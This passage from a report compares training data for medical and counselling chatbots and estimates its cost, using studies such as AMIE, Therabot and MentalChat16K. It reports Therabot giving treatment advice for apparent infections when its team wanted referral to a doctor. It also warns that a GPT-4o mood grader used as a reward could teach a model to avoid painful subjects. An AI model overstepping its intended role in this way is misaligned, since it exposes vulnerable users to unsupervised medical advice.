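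Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on the hardest part of OpenAI's HealthBench. At the time, only GPT-5 scored higher, at 46.2. Baichuan-M2 also came first among the compared models on conversations where a good reply needs to seek more context, a skill that practice with simulated patients should teach. However, its developers had also fine-tuned it on two million examples, about a fifth of them medical, and used two other stages of reinforcement learning. They did not report a version trained on real consultations instead of simulated ones. HealthBench grades only the final reply in a conversation, so a high score does not show that a model can conduct a whole consultation.

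Its successor puts even more emphasis on questioning patients. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes training by reinforcement learning on separate tasks, then distillation from several teacher models into one. It reports strong results on HealthBench and on ScanBench, which imitates the practical exams that medical students take with simulated patients. The model still makes rare but dangerous errors, and it handles only single episodes of illness, not care over months or years.

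### AMIE in a real clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. They built this version on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, without fine-tuning it on medical conversations or any other domain-specific data. After 50 conversations, they switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow.

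One hundred adults completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinic sent the conversation to the physician or nurse practitioner who would see them. A supervising physician watched each chat on a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk of harm. No chat had to be stopped, but supervisors spoke up three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. With only 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3% (the 95% upper confidence bound).

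Eight weeks later, physicians reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 cases (90%). The diagnosis was among its top three suggestions in 75% of cases and was its first suggestion in 56%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 cases no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and the clinicians who made these diagnoses had often read AMIE's suggestions first.

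Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had several advantages, including the patient's medical record, AMIE's notes and, in many cases, a physical examination. Brodeur and colleagues think AMIE's lack of context led it to rule out fewer diagnoses, which would mean more tests. If they are right, giving AMIE the medical record would help more than training it on further conversations. Transcripts from the clinic might still teach it which tests local physicians consider worthwhile, though experts could also write that guidance into its instructions.

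The study weakens the case for buying either source just to teach a model how to take a medical history. Clinicians shaped AMIE's behaviour by giving feedback on its prompts, which the team tested on simulated patients. The prompts took AMIE through five stages, from an introduction to a final check that the patient had understood, and included an instruction to track what it still needed to find out. These prompts may have helped AMIE avoid the problem in the Oxford study, where people often left out symptoms and the chatbots often failed to elicit them.

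Medical conversations may still be useful for training. Gemini had already been through Google's general training, which may have included medical conversations of both kinds, and Brodeur and colleagues did not compare it with a fine-tuned version. But a developer should now first test how well a current model performs with careful instructions. Training on new expert dialogues or real consultations then has to improve on that result, which is a much higher standard than improving on LLaMA-7B.

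The study also left out many of the people for whom extra training data might matter most. It excluded children, pregnant patients, anyone with a mental-health complaint, and anyone whom clinic staff had judged to need emergency care. Participants also had to speak English as their primary language and use a laptop or desktop computer rather than a phone. Two people who passed this screening had to leave the study during their chats because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other wanted to discuss their mental health, although their appointments listed different reasons. Patients will therefore raise sensitive subjects with a medical chatbot even if its developer tries to keep those subjects out.

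Real patients also rated AMIE lower than actors had in earlier studies, though their ratings were still good overall. Fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. A team that tests its chatbot only with role players could miss this distrust, which might lead patients to withhold details needed for a diagnosis.

### The medical evidence compared

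| Model | Conversations used | Comparison | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor (2023) | About 100,000 real online consultations | ChatGPT | Replies slightly closer to doctors' replies | The test rewarded the style of online doctors |
| HuatuoGPT (2023) | 95,754 real questions and conversations; 130,288 generated ones | Versions trained on each source alone | Real data led to more questions, generated data to fuller answers | Sample replies without scores; a language model had rewritten the doctors' replies |
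| Zhongjing (2023) | About 70,000 real conversations with rewritten replies, plus other medical data | With and without expert rankings | Rankings made replies safer and longer | Rankings added to the other data and did not replace any of it |
| AMIE (2024) | 98,919 clinic transcripts; 11,686 simulated dialogues per round | Primary care physicians, with actors as patients | AMIE diagnosed more accurately and rated higher on most measures | No separate test of each source; physicians unused to text chat |
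| Baichuan-M2 (2025) | Simulated consultations based on real records | Other models on HealthBench | Second only to GPT-5 on the hardest part | Base model, other data and training method all differed |
| AMIE (2026) | No domain-specific fine-tuning | Patients' own clinicians | Similar diagnoses; clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective | Clinicians had more information; no fine-tuned version for comparison |

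## Evidence from counselling models

The study of AMIE in a Boston clinic excluded people with mental-health complaints, so it provides no evidence about counselling. The fullest account of how training conversations shape a counselling model comes from work on Therabot, a chatbot that the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and his team at Dartmouth College began developing in 2019. They trained it on three kinds of data in turn and were satisfied only with dialogues they had written themselves.

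### Therabot's three datasets

The team began with hundreds of thousands of conversations from online forums where people with mental-health problems support one another. In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, Jacobson explained that the team chose them because research suggests that people benefit from hearing from others in the same situation, such as fellow cancer survivors. But when the team told the model that they felt depressed and asked what to do, it replied, in Jacobson's paraphrase, that it felt depressed every day, had a hard time getting out of bed and wanted its life to be over. The model had learned this from forum users, who often answer a despairing post by describing their own despair.

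The team then trained a new model on thousands of videos made for training therapists, in which a professional treats a consenting patient or an actor. When the team repeated the question, the new model typed "mm-hmm". It often traced the user's problems to their parents within about five exchanges. The team's clinicians would have been happy with about one in ten of its replies.

For the third dataset, the team wrote its own dialogues from treatment manuals, which set out what therapists in a clinical trial should do in each session so that they all deliver the same treatment. The writers went through each manual chapter by chapter and picked out the techniques that would work in a text chat. These included most of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The writers then invented a patient with a personality and a problem, and wrote both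 sides of the conversation, giving the therapist the replies they would want from Therabot. Another team member reviewed every dialogue before the model trained on it.

By about mid-2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, the team judged that about 90% of Therabot's replies were what it wanted. By 2025, more than 100 people had worked on the project for over 100,000 hours in total. Jacobson describes the writers as postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates, so the term "expert-written" fits their dialogues only loosely. Much of the expertise came from the manuals and the reviewers.

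The team spent the next two years looking for dangerous replies. For example, models tend to help anyone who wants to lose weight, including users who are already unhealthily thin. Testers also argued with Therabot about whether suicide could be ethical. Whenever the team found a bad reply, they wrote new dialogues to correct it. Like the nurses who rewrote Polaris's replies, they spent their time on mistakes the model had actually made.

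Writing the dialogues also let the team decide how Therabot should behave in difficult moments. Jacobson told Hepburn in *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now* that much of the training data shows the chatbot supporting someone through a crisis, because a person who will talk to Therabot may refuse any other help. If a user says "I love you", the chatbot should ask what makes them feel that way and not say it back.

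### Why this was not a controlled comparison

The rise from 10% to 90% is weaker evidence for writing dialogues by hand than it looks, because the team changed much more than the data. Jacobson told Hepburn that the team kept adopting newer base models as they appeared. A 2022 model would probably have given better replies than a 2019 one even if both had been trained on the same videos. The team also rated its own chatbot, and Jacobson does not describe a blind test in which raters judged replies from both versions by the same standard.

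The first two datasets also had faults that real conversations need not have. The forum posts came from fellow sufferers, and the videos recorded speech. A fairer test would have used only forum replies that offered support, and video transcripts rewritten as typed chat. The team also spent years finding and fixing the third model's faults, but does not seem to have done the same for the first two.

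Therabot's history is still useful because the cause of each failure is fairly clear: models write like fellow sufferers when trained on fellow sufferers' replies, and type listening noises when trained on transcribed speech. But none of the three datasets contained conversations between users and a chatbot, so it is not evidence about whether expert-written dialogues work better than logs of such conversations.

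### The Therabot trial

The team published a randomised trial of Therabot in March 2025. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Screening had shown that they had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 participants access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted users daily to start a conversation. They could then keep using it without prompts for another four weeks.

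Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports these as eight-week results, while Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* reports them as four-week results. The figures describe changes among Therabot users only, some of whom would have improved without treatment, so the comparison with controls on the waiting list is more informative. In all three groups, Therabot users improved significantly more than the controls at both four and eight weeks.

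Nearly everyone with access to Therabot used it. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. They rated their working relationship with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

Linda Michaels, a psychologist who chairs the Psychotherapy Action Network, criticised the trial in a letter to MindSite News, *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*. She objected that Therabot's developer had run the study, that the study was short, and that it measured symptoms when many people want therapy to help them understand themselves or improve their relationships. She also pointed out that the control group did nothing, although people often feel better after talking about their problems to a friend, a pet or a journal.

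Her point about the control group matters most for training data. The trial supports the claim that using Therabot is better than waiting, but the same might be true of any attentive chatbot. Heinz and colleagues also call for a comparison with an active treatment, as does a review of chatbots for eating disorders, *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*. Jacobson believes that Therabot is no worse than a human therapist and plans a trial to test this. Even that trial would not show whether the hand-written dialogues mattered. Testing that would require a control group using the same base model in the same app, instructed to act as a CBT therapist but not trained on the dialogues.

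The trial tested Therabot together with a human team that monitored its conversations. During the first half of the trial, Jacobson read nearly every message within about an hour. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) repeats the researchers' warning that such chatbots can be dangerous in a crisis without clinicians' oversight.

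Therabot ran on Falcon and Llama 2 during the trial, and both are far behind current models. As with AMIE, a developer would first have to find out how well a current model performs with careful instructions. Jacobson thinks telling a general model to act as a therapist is probably the least effective approach, but the trial did not test this.

Some other trials have used active controls. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment alone. This design can show whether a specialised chatbot is better than a general one, although the two may differ in more than their training.

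Woebot Health's original chatbot, Woebot, followed scripts, and the company could draw on its users' conversations when it built a generative version. Such logs show how people describe their problems to a counselling chatbot, which Therabot's writers had to imagine. But a scripted chatbot can handle only the conversations its designers planned for, so its users may have had little chance to say anything else. In a two-week trial, 81 adults used the generative version and 79 used a scripted one. The trial compared the two technologies, so it could not show what the earlier conversations contributed.

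### The questions nobody had written

Therabot's users talked about divorce, unemployment and trouble sleeping, much as therapy clients do. They also described physical symptoms, which the team had not anticipated. Several people described in detail what seemed to be a sexually transmitted infection and asked how to treat it. Therabot assessed their symptoms and suggested treatments, although the team wanted it to send them to a doctor. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but the team still contacted everyone involved and recommended that they see a doctor.

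This is a clear example of a coverage gap. CBT manuals don't cover infections, so writers who worked through them had no reason to write dialogues about infections. The base model could already answer some medical questions, and the dialogues hadn't trained it not to. A few dozen dialogues in which the therapist refers such questions to a doctor might have prevented the problem. Logs from a general chatbot could have shown that these dialogues were needed, since people often ask chatbots about their health.

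Another surprise was that some users wrote just to check in, as they might with a friend. The writers had given every invented patient a problem, so their dialogues may have contained few such conversations.

The team might not have found the medical questions without a trial. Staff corrected inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, 13 times. About 101 people sent Therabot an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in total, so staff made about one correction for every 2,000 messages. If these replies were spread evenly, testers who sent 1,000 realistic messages would have a 61% chance of seeing none (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Testers who kept to the subjects in the manuals would almost certainly have missed the problem.

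### MentalChat16K: real interviews against generated questions

Xu, Orzechowski and colleagues (2025), in *MentalChat16K*, made a more direct comparison by training the same base models on different data. Their real conversations came from 378 sessions in which health coaches supported people caring for a relative in palliative or hospice care. Privacy rules prevented them from sending the transcripts to a commercial model, so they used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model they could run themselves, to condense each page into one question and one answer. This produced 6,338 pairs after filtering. For the synthetic data, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 9,775 question-and-answer pairs on 33 subjects, in proportions taken from a counselling website.

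Xu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on the interview data, on the synthetic data, and on both together. They tested the fine-tuned models on 200 questions from Reddit and a mental-health forum. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including empathy and safety. A postdoctoral researcher and three master's students, none described as a clinician, ranked the replies to 50 of the questions against those of other models. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, with the automated scores averaged across the seven qualities.

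| Training data | GPT-4 Turbo's score | Gemini Pro's score | Average human rank (1 is best, 7 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this data | 5.68 | 6.95 | 5.15 |
| Interviews | 7.38 | 8.18 | 3.30 |
| Synthetic | 7.86 | 7.97 | 1.90 |
| Both | 7.70 | 8.04 | 2.60 |

The two automated graders differed on which source was better, as they did for most of the other models too. GPT-4 Turbo almost always ranked the versions trained on synthetic data higher, while Gemini usually ranked those trained on interviews higher. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 Turbo was biased towards the style of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model from the same company. This is plausible, but the human raters also ranked the synthetic version first for five of the seven base models, and the combined version first for the other two.

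This is the best evidence here that generated data can beat real sessions, but the comparison put the real sessions at a disadvantage. A small model had rewritten every exchange, and splitting sessions into single pairs had removed most of their context. The interviews were about caring for a dying relative, and 415 of the 421 carers who completed a survey were women. There were about 50% more synthetic questions, and their subjects were much closer to those in the test. The synthetic answers were also longer, averaging 364 words compared with 236, and the raters may have liked the extra detail.

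Adding the interviews to the synthetic data usually made the human rankings worse. Xu and colleagues advise caution about combining the two datasets because the datasets cover such different people and problems. A developer with a more relevant set of real conversations might get a better result.

Later researchers can easily lose track of how a dataset was made. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), a study of whether language models can grade counselling replies, describes the 6,338 pairs as transcripts of real conversations between clinicians and young people. But according to Xu and colleagues, a model wrote the pairs from sessions with carers. Anyone who buys or downloads "real" counselling data should ask to see an original transcript beside the training example made from it.

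### Psych8k against synthetic sessions

Psych8k, another dataset of rewritten sessions, contains about 8,000 single question-and-answer exchanges that GPT-4 produced from 260 recordings of real counselling. *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with synthetic sessions based on psychological questionnaires from 2,090 people in a German research project, some with major depression and some without. For each person, one copy of a language model played the client described by the answers, and another played a CBT therapist. The researchers did this with seven different models, producing seven synthetic datasets.

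They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on each dataset and separately on Psych8k. One test used 1,612 questions from mock licensing exams for counsellors. In another, the models had to identify patterns of thinking in a client's statements. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed answers and wrong ones. The synthetic sessions in the table are those generated by Google's Gemma.

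| Test | Untuned Llama | Trained on Psych8k | Trained on synthetic sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions, answered directly | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Licensing questions, with reasoning first | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Distorted ways of thinking | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Three broad beliefs about oneself | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Nineteen narrower beliefs | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Whether the sessions were real or synthetic made very little difference to these scores. Fine-tuning sometimes lowered them, and the untuned model came first on three of the five tests. However, exam questions are a poor measure of how well a model talks to a client. Vu and colleagues also had therapists compare replies to prompts from a set of 120 designed to expose weaknesses in counselling models, without telling them which model had written which reply. The therapists preferred the model trained on Gemma's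 sessions to both the untuned Llama and the model trained on Psych8k, although they often judged it tied with the Psych8k model.

The synthetic data had some advantages. Vu and colleagues chose the Gemma version for its strong test scores, so they compared Psych8k with one of the best of seven synthetic datasets. The synthetic data also contained whole sessions, while Psych8k contained only single exchanges. But the prompts called for a single reply, which should have suited Psych8k. The results suggest that synthetic sessions can match real sessions that GPT-4 has already rewritten. No model in this study was trained on the original conversations.

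Real information about clients may improve synthetic sessions. When Vu and colleagues generated sessions without the questionnaires, using only details such as age and family background, therapists gave the simulated therapist lower scores for six of the seven generators. For Gemma, the average fell from 15.3 to 14.5 out of 18. The remaining generator's score rose from 13.8 to 15.9. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between sessions.

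*Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout et al., 2026) drew more on real therapy. It used 76 diagrams, based on therapy transcripts, showing how a client's thoughts, feelings and habits affected one another, such as a fear of judgement leading to overthinking. GPT-4o then wrote 760 new sessions based on these diagrams and on strategies the real therapists had used. Four clinicians ranked the sessions above those from three other synthetic datasets for authenticity, safety and the counsellor's competence. However, the transcripts came from only six patients, so the sessions are much less varied than a reader might expect from a set of 760.

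*MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) compares synthetic counselling sessions generated in different ways. Its own method uses several specialised models to compose each of the counsellor's replies. Seven psychologists preferred the resulting sessions in 77.2% of judgements over sessions generated with a prompt adapted from the Psych8k project. The paper calls this second method "Psych8k", which readers could mistake for real data. Because both sets of sessions were synthetic, the result is good evidence about how to generate dialogues, but not about whether real ones are better.

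### How synthetic sessions differ from human ones

Synthetic counselling sessions are usually much shorter than human ones, which averaged about 36 exchanges in Qi and Inaba's comparison. Gong and colleagues found that clients in synthetic sessions also respond less realistically to what the counsellor has just said.

Developers can partly correct session length by changing the settings. Vu and colleagues set a minimum of 15 turns per session, and their datasets averaged about 16 to 25 exchanges. MAGneT's sessions run to about 40 messages, or 20 exchanges, still well short of the human average. Longer sessions won't necessarily help if the client improves regardless of what the counsellor does, because the model would be trained on more turns with the same fault.

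The way researchers grade synthetic sessions may make this worse. Vu and colleagues' criteria for the client describe an ideal session. A client scores highest for brief, simple messages with well-timed pauses and for letting the therapist end the session, and gets no points on that last item for taking over the ending. Real chatbot users often just leave. A team that kept only the highest-scoring sessions could remove the long-winded and uncooperative clients its model most needed to practise with.

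### Automated graders, clinicians and patients' symptoms

Much of this evidence depends on language models as judges, and the MentalChat16K results show that changing the judge can change the winner. These judges can also score too generously. Vu and colleagues had four language models and two therapists score the same 35 synthetic sessions. The language models gave nearly perfect scores, while the therapists were more critical. The models' scores also agreed with one another much more than with the therapists' scores, so adding more models may not correct the bias.

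In *MAGneT*, GPT-4o rated the mood of simulated clients with a negative attitude as slightly worse after MAGneT's sessions than after the rival method's. Psychologists who compared 34 pairs of these sessions preferred MAGneT's on all nine criteria, by margins such as 27 to 2 for safety. Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych think that CBT leads such clients to voice more negative feelings, and that GPT-4o treated this as a sign of failure. A developer who used GPT-4o's mood ratings as a reward could train a counselling model to avoid painful subjects.

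Clinicians are more credible judges, but they disagree too. The reliability of the therapists' scores in Vu and colleagues' study was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's experts disagreed on about a quarter of replies. Clinicians can tell whether a reply follows good practice, but not whether the person who received it felt better a month later.

Patients' symptoms are the most direct measure of that, but nobody in these studies used them to compare sources of training data. Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

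n ≈ 16 / d²

people in each group, where d is the difference between the groups' average outcomes, measured in standard deviations. A large difference of 0.8, such as a good treatment might show against a waiting list, requires about 25 people per group. Two versions of the same chatbot, one trained on expert-written dialogues and the other on logs, would probably differ much less. If d were 0.2, the trial would need about 400 people per group, or nearly four times as many in total as Therabot's. It would also be too small to compare suicide attempts or other rare harms, so researchers would still need clinicians to examine how each version responds in a crisis.

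## Estimating the cost of each source

None of the medical or counselling studies establishes which source trains a better model, so many teams will choose partly on cost. Experts charge for every dialogue they write. Logs cost more to set up, and the cost of each conversation then depends on how many messages someone has to read to find it.

### What clinicians earn for training AI

Ordinary wages are a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of expert-written dialogues. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put mean hourly pay in May 2025 at $129.78 for psychiatrists, $122.99 for family physicians, $54.21 for clinical and counselling psychologists, and $37.00 for marriage and family therapists. Counsellors who treat mental illness or addiction earned $30.98, about a quarter of what psychiatrists earned. These wages are for employees, and a developer who hires through a recruiting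 platform may also pay a fee.

AI training work can pay much more. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* describes a listing that offered psychiatry experts up to $350 an hour to design clinical scenarios and evaluate a model's replies. The listing came from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers and says its jobs pay $105 an hour on average. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'* (Angelo, 2026) puts that average at $86. None of these figures is a safe basis for a budget, because both averages cover every field, including sports journalism, and $350 is the top of one advertised range.

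Job advertisements are more specific, though they show what recruiters offer, not what people end up earning. Mercor's *Medical Expert* offers physicians $130–180 an hour. Hackajob's *Child & Adolescent Mental Health Clinical Advisor (AI Safety Benchmark Project)* offered $80–150 for help testing how companion chatbots respond to teenagers. OpenTrain AI's *Mental Health Crisis Prevention Expert for AI Training* (2026) offers licensed clinicians $50–90, and Prolific's *Mental Health Professionals* lists $8–65. Some specialists would take a pay cut, since Outlier AI's *Radiologists Needed for AI Training* (2026) offers up to $120 an hour and American radiologists earn $183.43 on average.

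Pay varies by platform as well as by profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the pay advertised on 15 platforms for medical and nursing work. In early December 2026, the median ranged from $37 an hour at Invisible to $180 at Handshake AI. Location probably explains some of this gap. A Chinese medical graduate interviewed for Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* ("The doctors training large models can't go on", 2026) earned 13,000 yuan a month, or roughly $10 an hour, for scoring a health chatbot's replies.

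### The cost of 500 crisis conversations

Suppose a team wants 500 conversations in which the user is in crisis. If experts write them, the cost is

N × h × w × (1 + r)

where N is the number of dialogues, h is the hours needed to write one, w is the hourly rate and r is the time spent on review as a share of writing time. If the team takes them from logs, the cost is

F + N × [k × m × w + h′ × w × (1 + r)]

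Here F is the fixed cost of consent, security and legal work, k is the number of flagged messages that reviewers read for each true case, m is the number of hours needed to read one message, and h′ is the number of hours a clinician needs to write a new final reply. Both sources need a behaviour policy, so its cost does not affect the comparison.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly rate (w) | $100 | Assumption, within the advertised ranges |
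| Writing one dialogue (h) | 2 hours | Assumption |
| Review share (r) | 50% | Assumption |
| Fixed cost of logs (F) | $100,000 | Assumption |
| Flagged messages per true case (k) | 112 or 12 | Calculated for a case in every 10,000 messages and a classifier with 90% sensitivity (assumptions) and 99% or 99.9% specificity |
| Reading one flagged message (m) | 1 minute | Assumption |
| Writing a new final reply (h′) | 30 minutes | Assumption |

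The estimate of two hours per dialogue has some support from another field. According to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering advanced science questions for OpenAI, and each question took about two hours. A clinician might write a short crisis dialogue in less time, or need a whole day for one with 40 exchanges.

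| | Expert-written | Logs, 99% specificity | Logs, 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent, security and legal work | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Reading flagged messages | None | $93,300 (933 hours) | $10,000 (100 hours) |
| Writing | $100,000 (1,000 hours) | $25,000 (250 hours) | $25,000 (250 hours) |
| Reviewing the writing | $50,000 (500 hours) | $12,500 (125 hours) | $12,500 (125 hours) |
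| Total | $150,000 | $230,800 | $147,500 |

With the better classifier, the two sources cost almost the same. The break-even point is 15 flagged messages per true case, and above that, expert-written dialogues are cheaper. With the weaker classifier, logs are cheaper only if each written dialogue takes more than about 3.1 hours.

The cheaper source also depends on the number of conversations, because a larger order spreads the fixed cost of using logs. Each written dialogue costs $300. After the fixed cost, each conversation from the logs costs $95 with the better classifier, which flags 12 messages per case, and about $262 with the weaker one, which flags 112. Logs therefore become cheaper after about 490 conversations with the better classifier and about 2,600 with the weaker one. A company that already has valid consent and secure storage could treat most of the fixed cost as spent, and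 logs would then be cheaper from the first conversation with either classifier.

### Which assumptions matter most

One minute per message could well be too little. A medically trained annotator told Yicai that labelling a new patient's record took two or three minutes, and that 20 might not be enough for a patient with a long history. That job involved 10 to 60 or more labels per patient. A reviewer looking for crises makes only one decision, but must read the surrounding messages to judge a statement like "I don't want to be here any more". At two minutes per message, the logs would cost $157,500 with the better classifier and about $324,000 with the weaker one. Reading costs would also double if the team had to discard half of the true cases as repetitive or too easy to trace to a person.

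Having several people check each message would cost even more. If three people each spent a minute on each of the 56,000 flagged messages, they would need 2,800 hours in total. A team can avoid most of this work by having one person remove the false flags and saving the extra checks for the true cases. More checking doesn't always improve the labels. At the company where the Chinese graduate worked, two people scored every conversation and agreed on a result, which a team leader then checked. The leader sent work back if it contained too many perfect scores, so the reviewers looked for faults in replies they thought were good.

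Removing false flags might not require a $100-an-hour clinician. At the average counsellor's wage of about $31 an hour, spending 933 hours reading flagged messages would cost about $29,000 instead of $93,300, and the break-even point would rise from 15 messages per case to about 48. However, a less experienced reader might discard the indirect cases that the team most needs.

Higher pay generally favours logs, because they require fewer hours of writing. If psychiatrists did all the work at $350 an hour, the break-even point would be about 100 messages per case. At $50 an hour, 500 written dialogues would cost $75,000, less than the assumed $100,000 fixed cost of using logs. That fixed cost is the least certain figure in the example. If it were $19,000, the two sources would cost about the same even with the weaker classifier.

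### Common and rare problems

An expert can write a dialogue about a rare emergency in roughly the same time as one about a common emergency, but finding a rare emergency in logs requires reading far more conversations. The next table keeps the same assumptions and changes only how common the cases are. The written dialogues cost $150,000 in every row.

| True cases (assumed) | Messages searched for 500 cases | Logs, 99% specificity | Logs, 99.9% specificity |
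|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 messages | 56,000 | $139,000 | $138,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 560,000 | $148,000 | $139,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.6 million | $231,000 | $148,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 56 million | $1.06 million | $231,000 |

Reading costs rise about as much when cases are ten times rarer as when false flags are ten times more common. At one case in 10 million messages, the rate suggested earlier for a new mother with psychosis whose baby is in the room, even the better classifier would flag about 11,000 messages per true case. Reading them would take 185 hours and cost $18,500, compared with $300 for a written dialogue. Few companies would have enough messages to find 500 such cases, however much they spent.

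For common problems, logs save more money as the number of conversations needed grows. Suppose a team wants 5,000 conversations about a subject that comes up in one message in ten. Experts would charge $1.5 million to write them. Getting them from logs with the weaker classifier would cost about $484,000, most of it for new replies.

Better classifiers are making rare cases cheaper to find. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have exceeded a specificity of 99.99% for suicidal messages in Moore and colleagues' logs. At 99.99%, finding 500 cases at a prevalence of one in 10,000 would take only about 17 hours of reading. The total cost would be about $139,000, including the fixed cost of $100,000. Running the classifier on 5.6 million messages would add about $1,400, assuming 500 tokens per message and $0.50 per million tokens. A classifier that also read the preceding conversation might use ten times as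 many tokens.

However, a stricter classifier may miss more of the indirect messages, so the team might still have to pay for expert-written dialogues to cover them.

### Therabot's 100,000 hours

In this example, writing and reviewing 500 dialogues takes 1,500 hours. Therabot's team spent more than 100,000 hours, but that total includes software development and years of testing, so it does not show how long the dialogues took to write. At the average psychologist's wage, 100,000 hours would cost about $5.4 million. The actual wage bill was probably lower, since many of the writers were students.

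Jacobson's interview doesn't give a cost per dialogue either. When the host of What's Your Problem? asked whether the team had written the equivalent of thousands of hours of sessions, he answered "hundreds of thousands". If he meant hours, the team would have had to write sessions faster than people could hold them, so he may have meant dialogues or single exchanges. A developer planning a similar chatbot can still learn from the total that the first batch of dialogues may be a small part of the budget.

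### Costs that do not appear on an invoice

Reading about suicide and abuse all day can harm reviewers. *The Hidden Human Cost Behind AI Companion Bots* (Argamon, 2026) draws attention to the psychological burden on workers who label data for these products. Jacobson told the podcast that he slept little while monitoring users' messages in the Therabot trial. If a team limited reviewers to four hours of crisis messages a day (an assumption), 933 hours of reading would take 233 working days. If it paid them for a full eight-hour day and gave them no other useful work, the reading would cost $187,000 instead of $93,300. Experts who spend 1,000 hours writing dialogues with invented suicidal users may need similar limits.

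Pressure to cut costs can make this worse. The annotator who spoke to Yicai said his daily target rose from 150 patients to 300, which leaves two minutes per patient in a ten-hour day. Even at that pace, he could no longer earn his full bonus.

Stored logs also expose a company to lawsuits and fines if they leak. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a leak that costs $7 million, which is close to what BetterHelp and Cerebral had to pay, although those companies had shared the data themselves. The expected cost is $70,000 a year, or $350,000 if the company keeps the logs for five years. This would outweigh any saving in the 500-conversation example, so a team should delete the conversations it does not select as soon as it can. Invented dialogues carry almost none of this risk, as long as the writers don't copy details from their own patients.

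Collecting real conversations can burden users and people close to them in ways that don't appear in the developer's budget. If we assume that 20% of users agree when asked for consent after a crisis, a team must contact 2,500 people to obtain 500 conversations. The other 2,000 are reminded of the crisis and get nothing in return. Buying session recordings from clients raises a different problem, since the recordings also contain the therapist's words. WHYY's *The future of AI-powered therapy is here and mostly unregulated* describes therapists' alarm at a website that paid clients to upload recordings of their sessions, because some clients had not told their therapists.

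Training data also goes out of date as users' habits, clinical guidelines and crisis services change. Suppose a team has to replace its 500 conversations twice, and its original consent process and secure storage still work. All three sets would cost $450,000 as written dialogues. With logs, the team would pay the fixed cost only once, so the three sets would cost $242,500 with the better classifier and $492,500 with the weaker one. Some updates will cost less. If a crisis line changes its number, for example, the team can correct the affected replies and keep the rest of each conversation.

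## Combining real questions with expert answers

Clinicians can combine the two sources by writing new final replies to real users' messages, as in the cost estimates for logs. They can also correct a model's replies, write the criteria for grading them, or answer artificial messages that resemble real ones. These methods differ mainly in how much clinician time they need and how much of users' text they use for training.

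### Writing and correcting replies

A team can pair real messages with expert replies in four steps:

1. Select consented conversations, favouring situations that the training set lacks.
2. Change identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have one clinician write the next reply, following the behaviour policy, and another review it.
4. Train on that reply alone, with everything before it masked.

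The team can also have clinicians correct the model's own replies, as Polaris's nurses did. The model answers the same messages, and a clinician rewrites only the unacceptable replies. Suppose 20 of 100 replies fail, and a clinician needs two minutes to judge a reply and 30 to rewrite one or write one from scratch. The work takes about 13 hours, compared with 50 hours to write all 100 replies from scratch. Including the time spent judging all 100 replies, each correction takes 40 minutes, slightly more than writing a new reply, but it fixes a mistake the model actually made, and the original and corrected replies form a preference pair.

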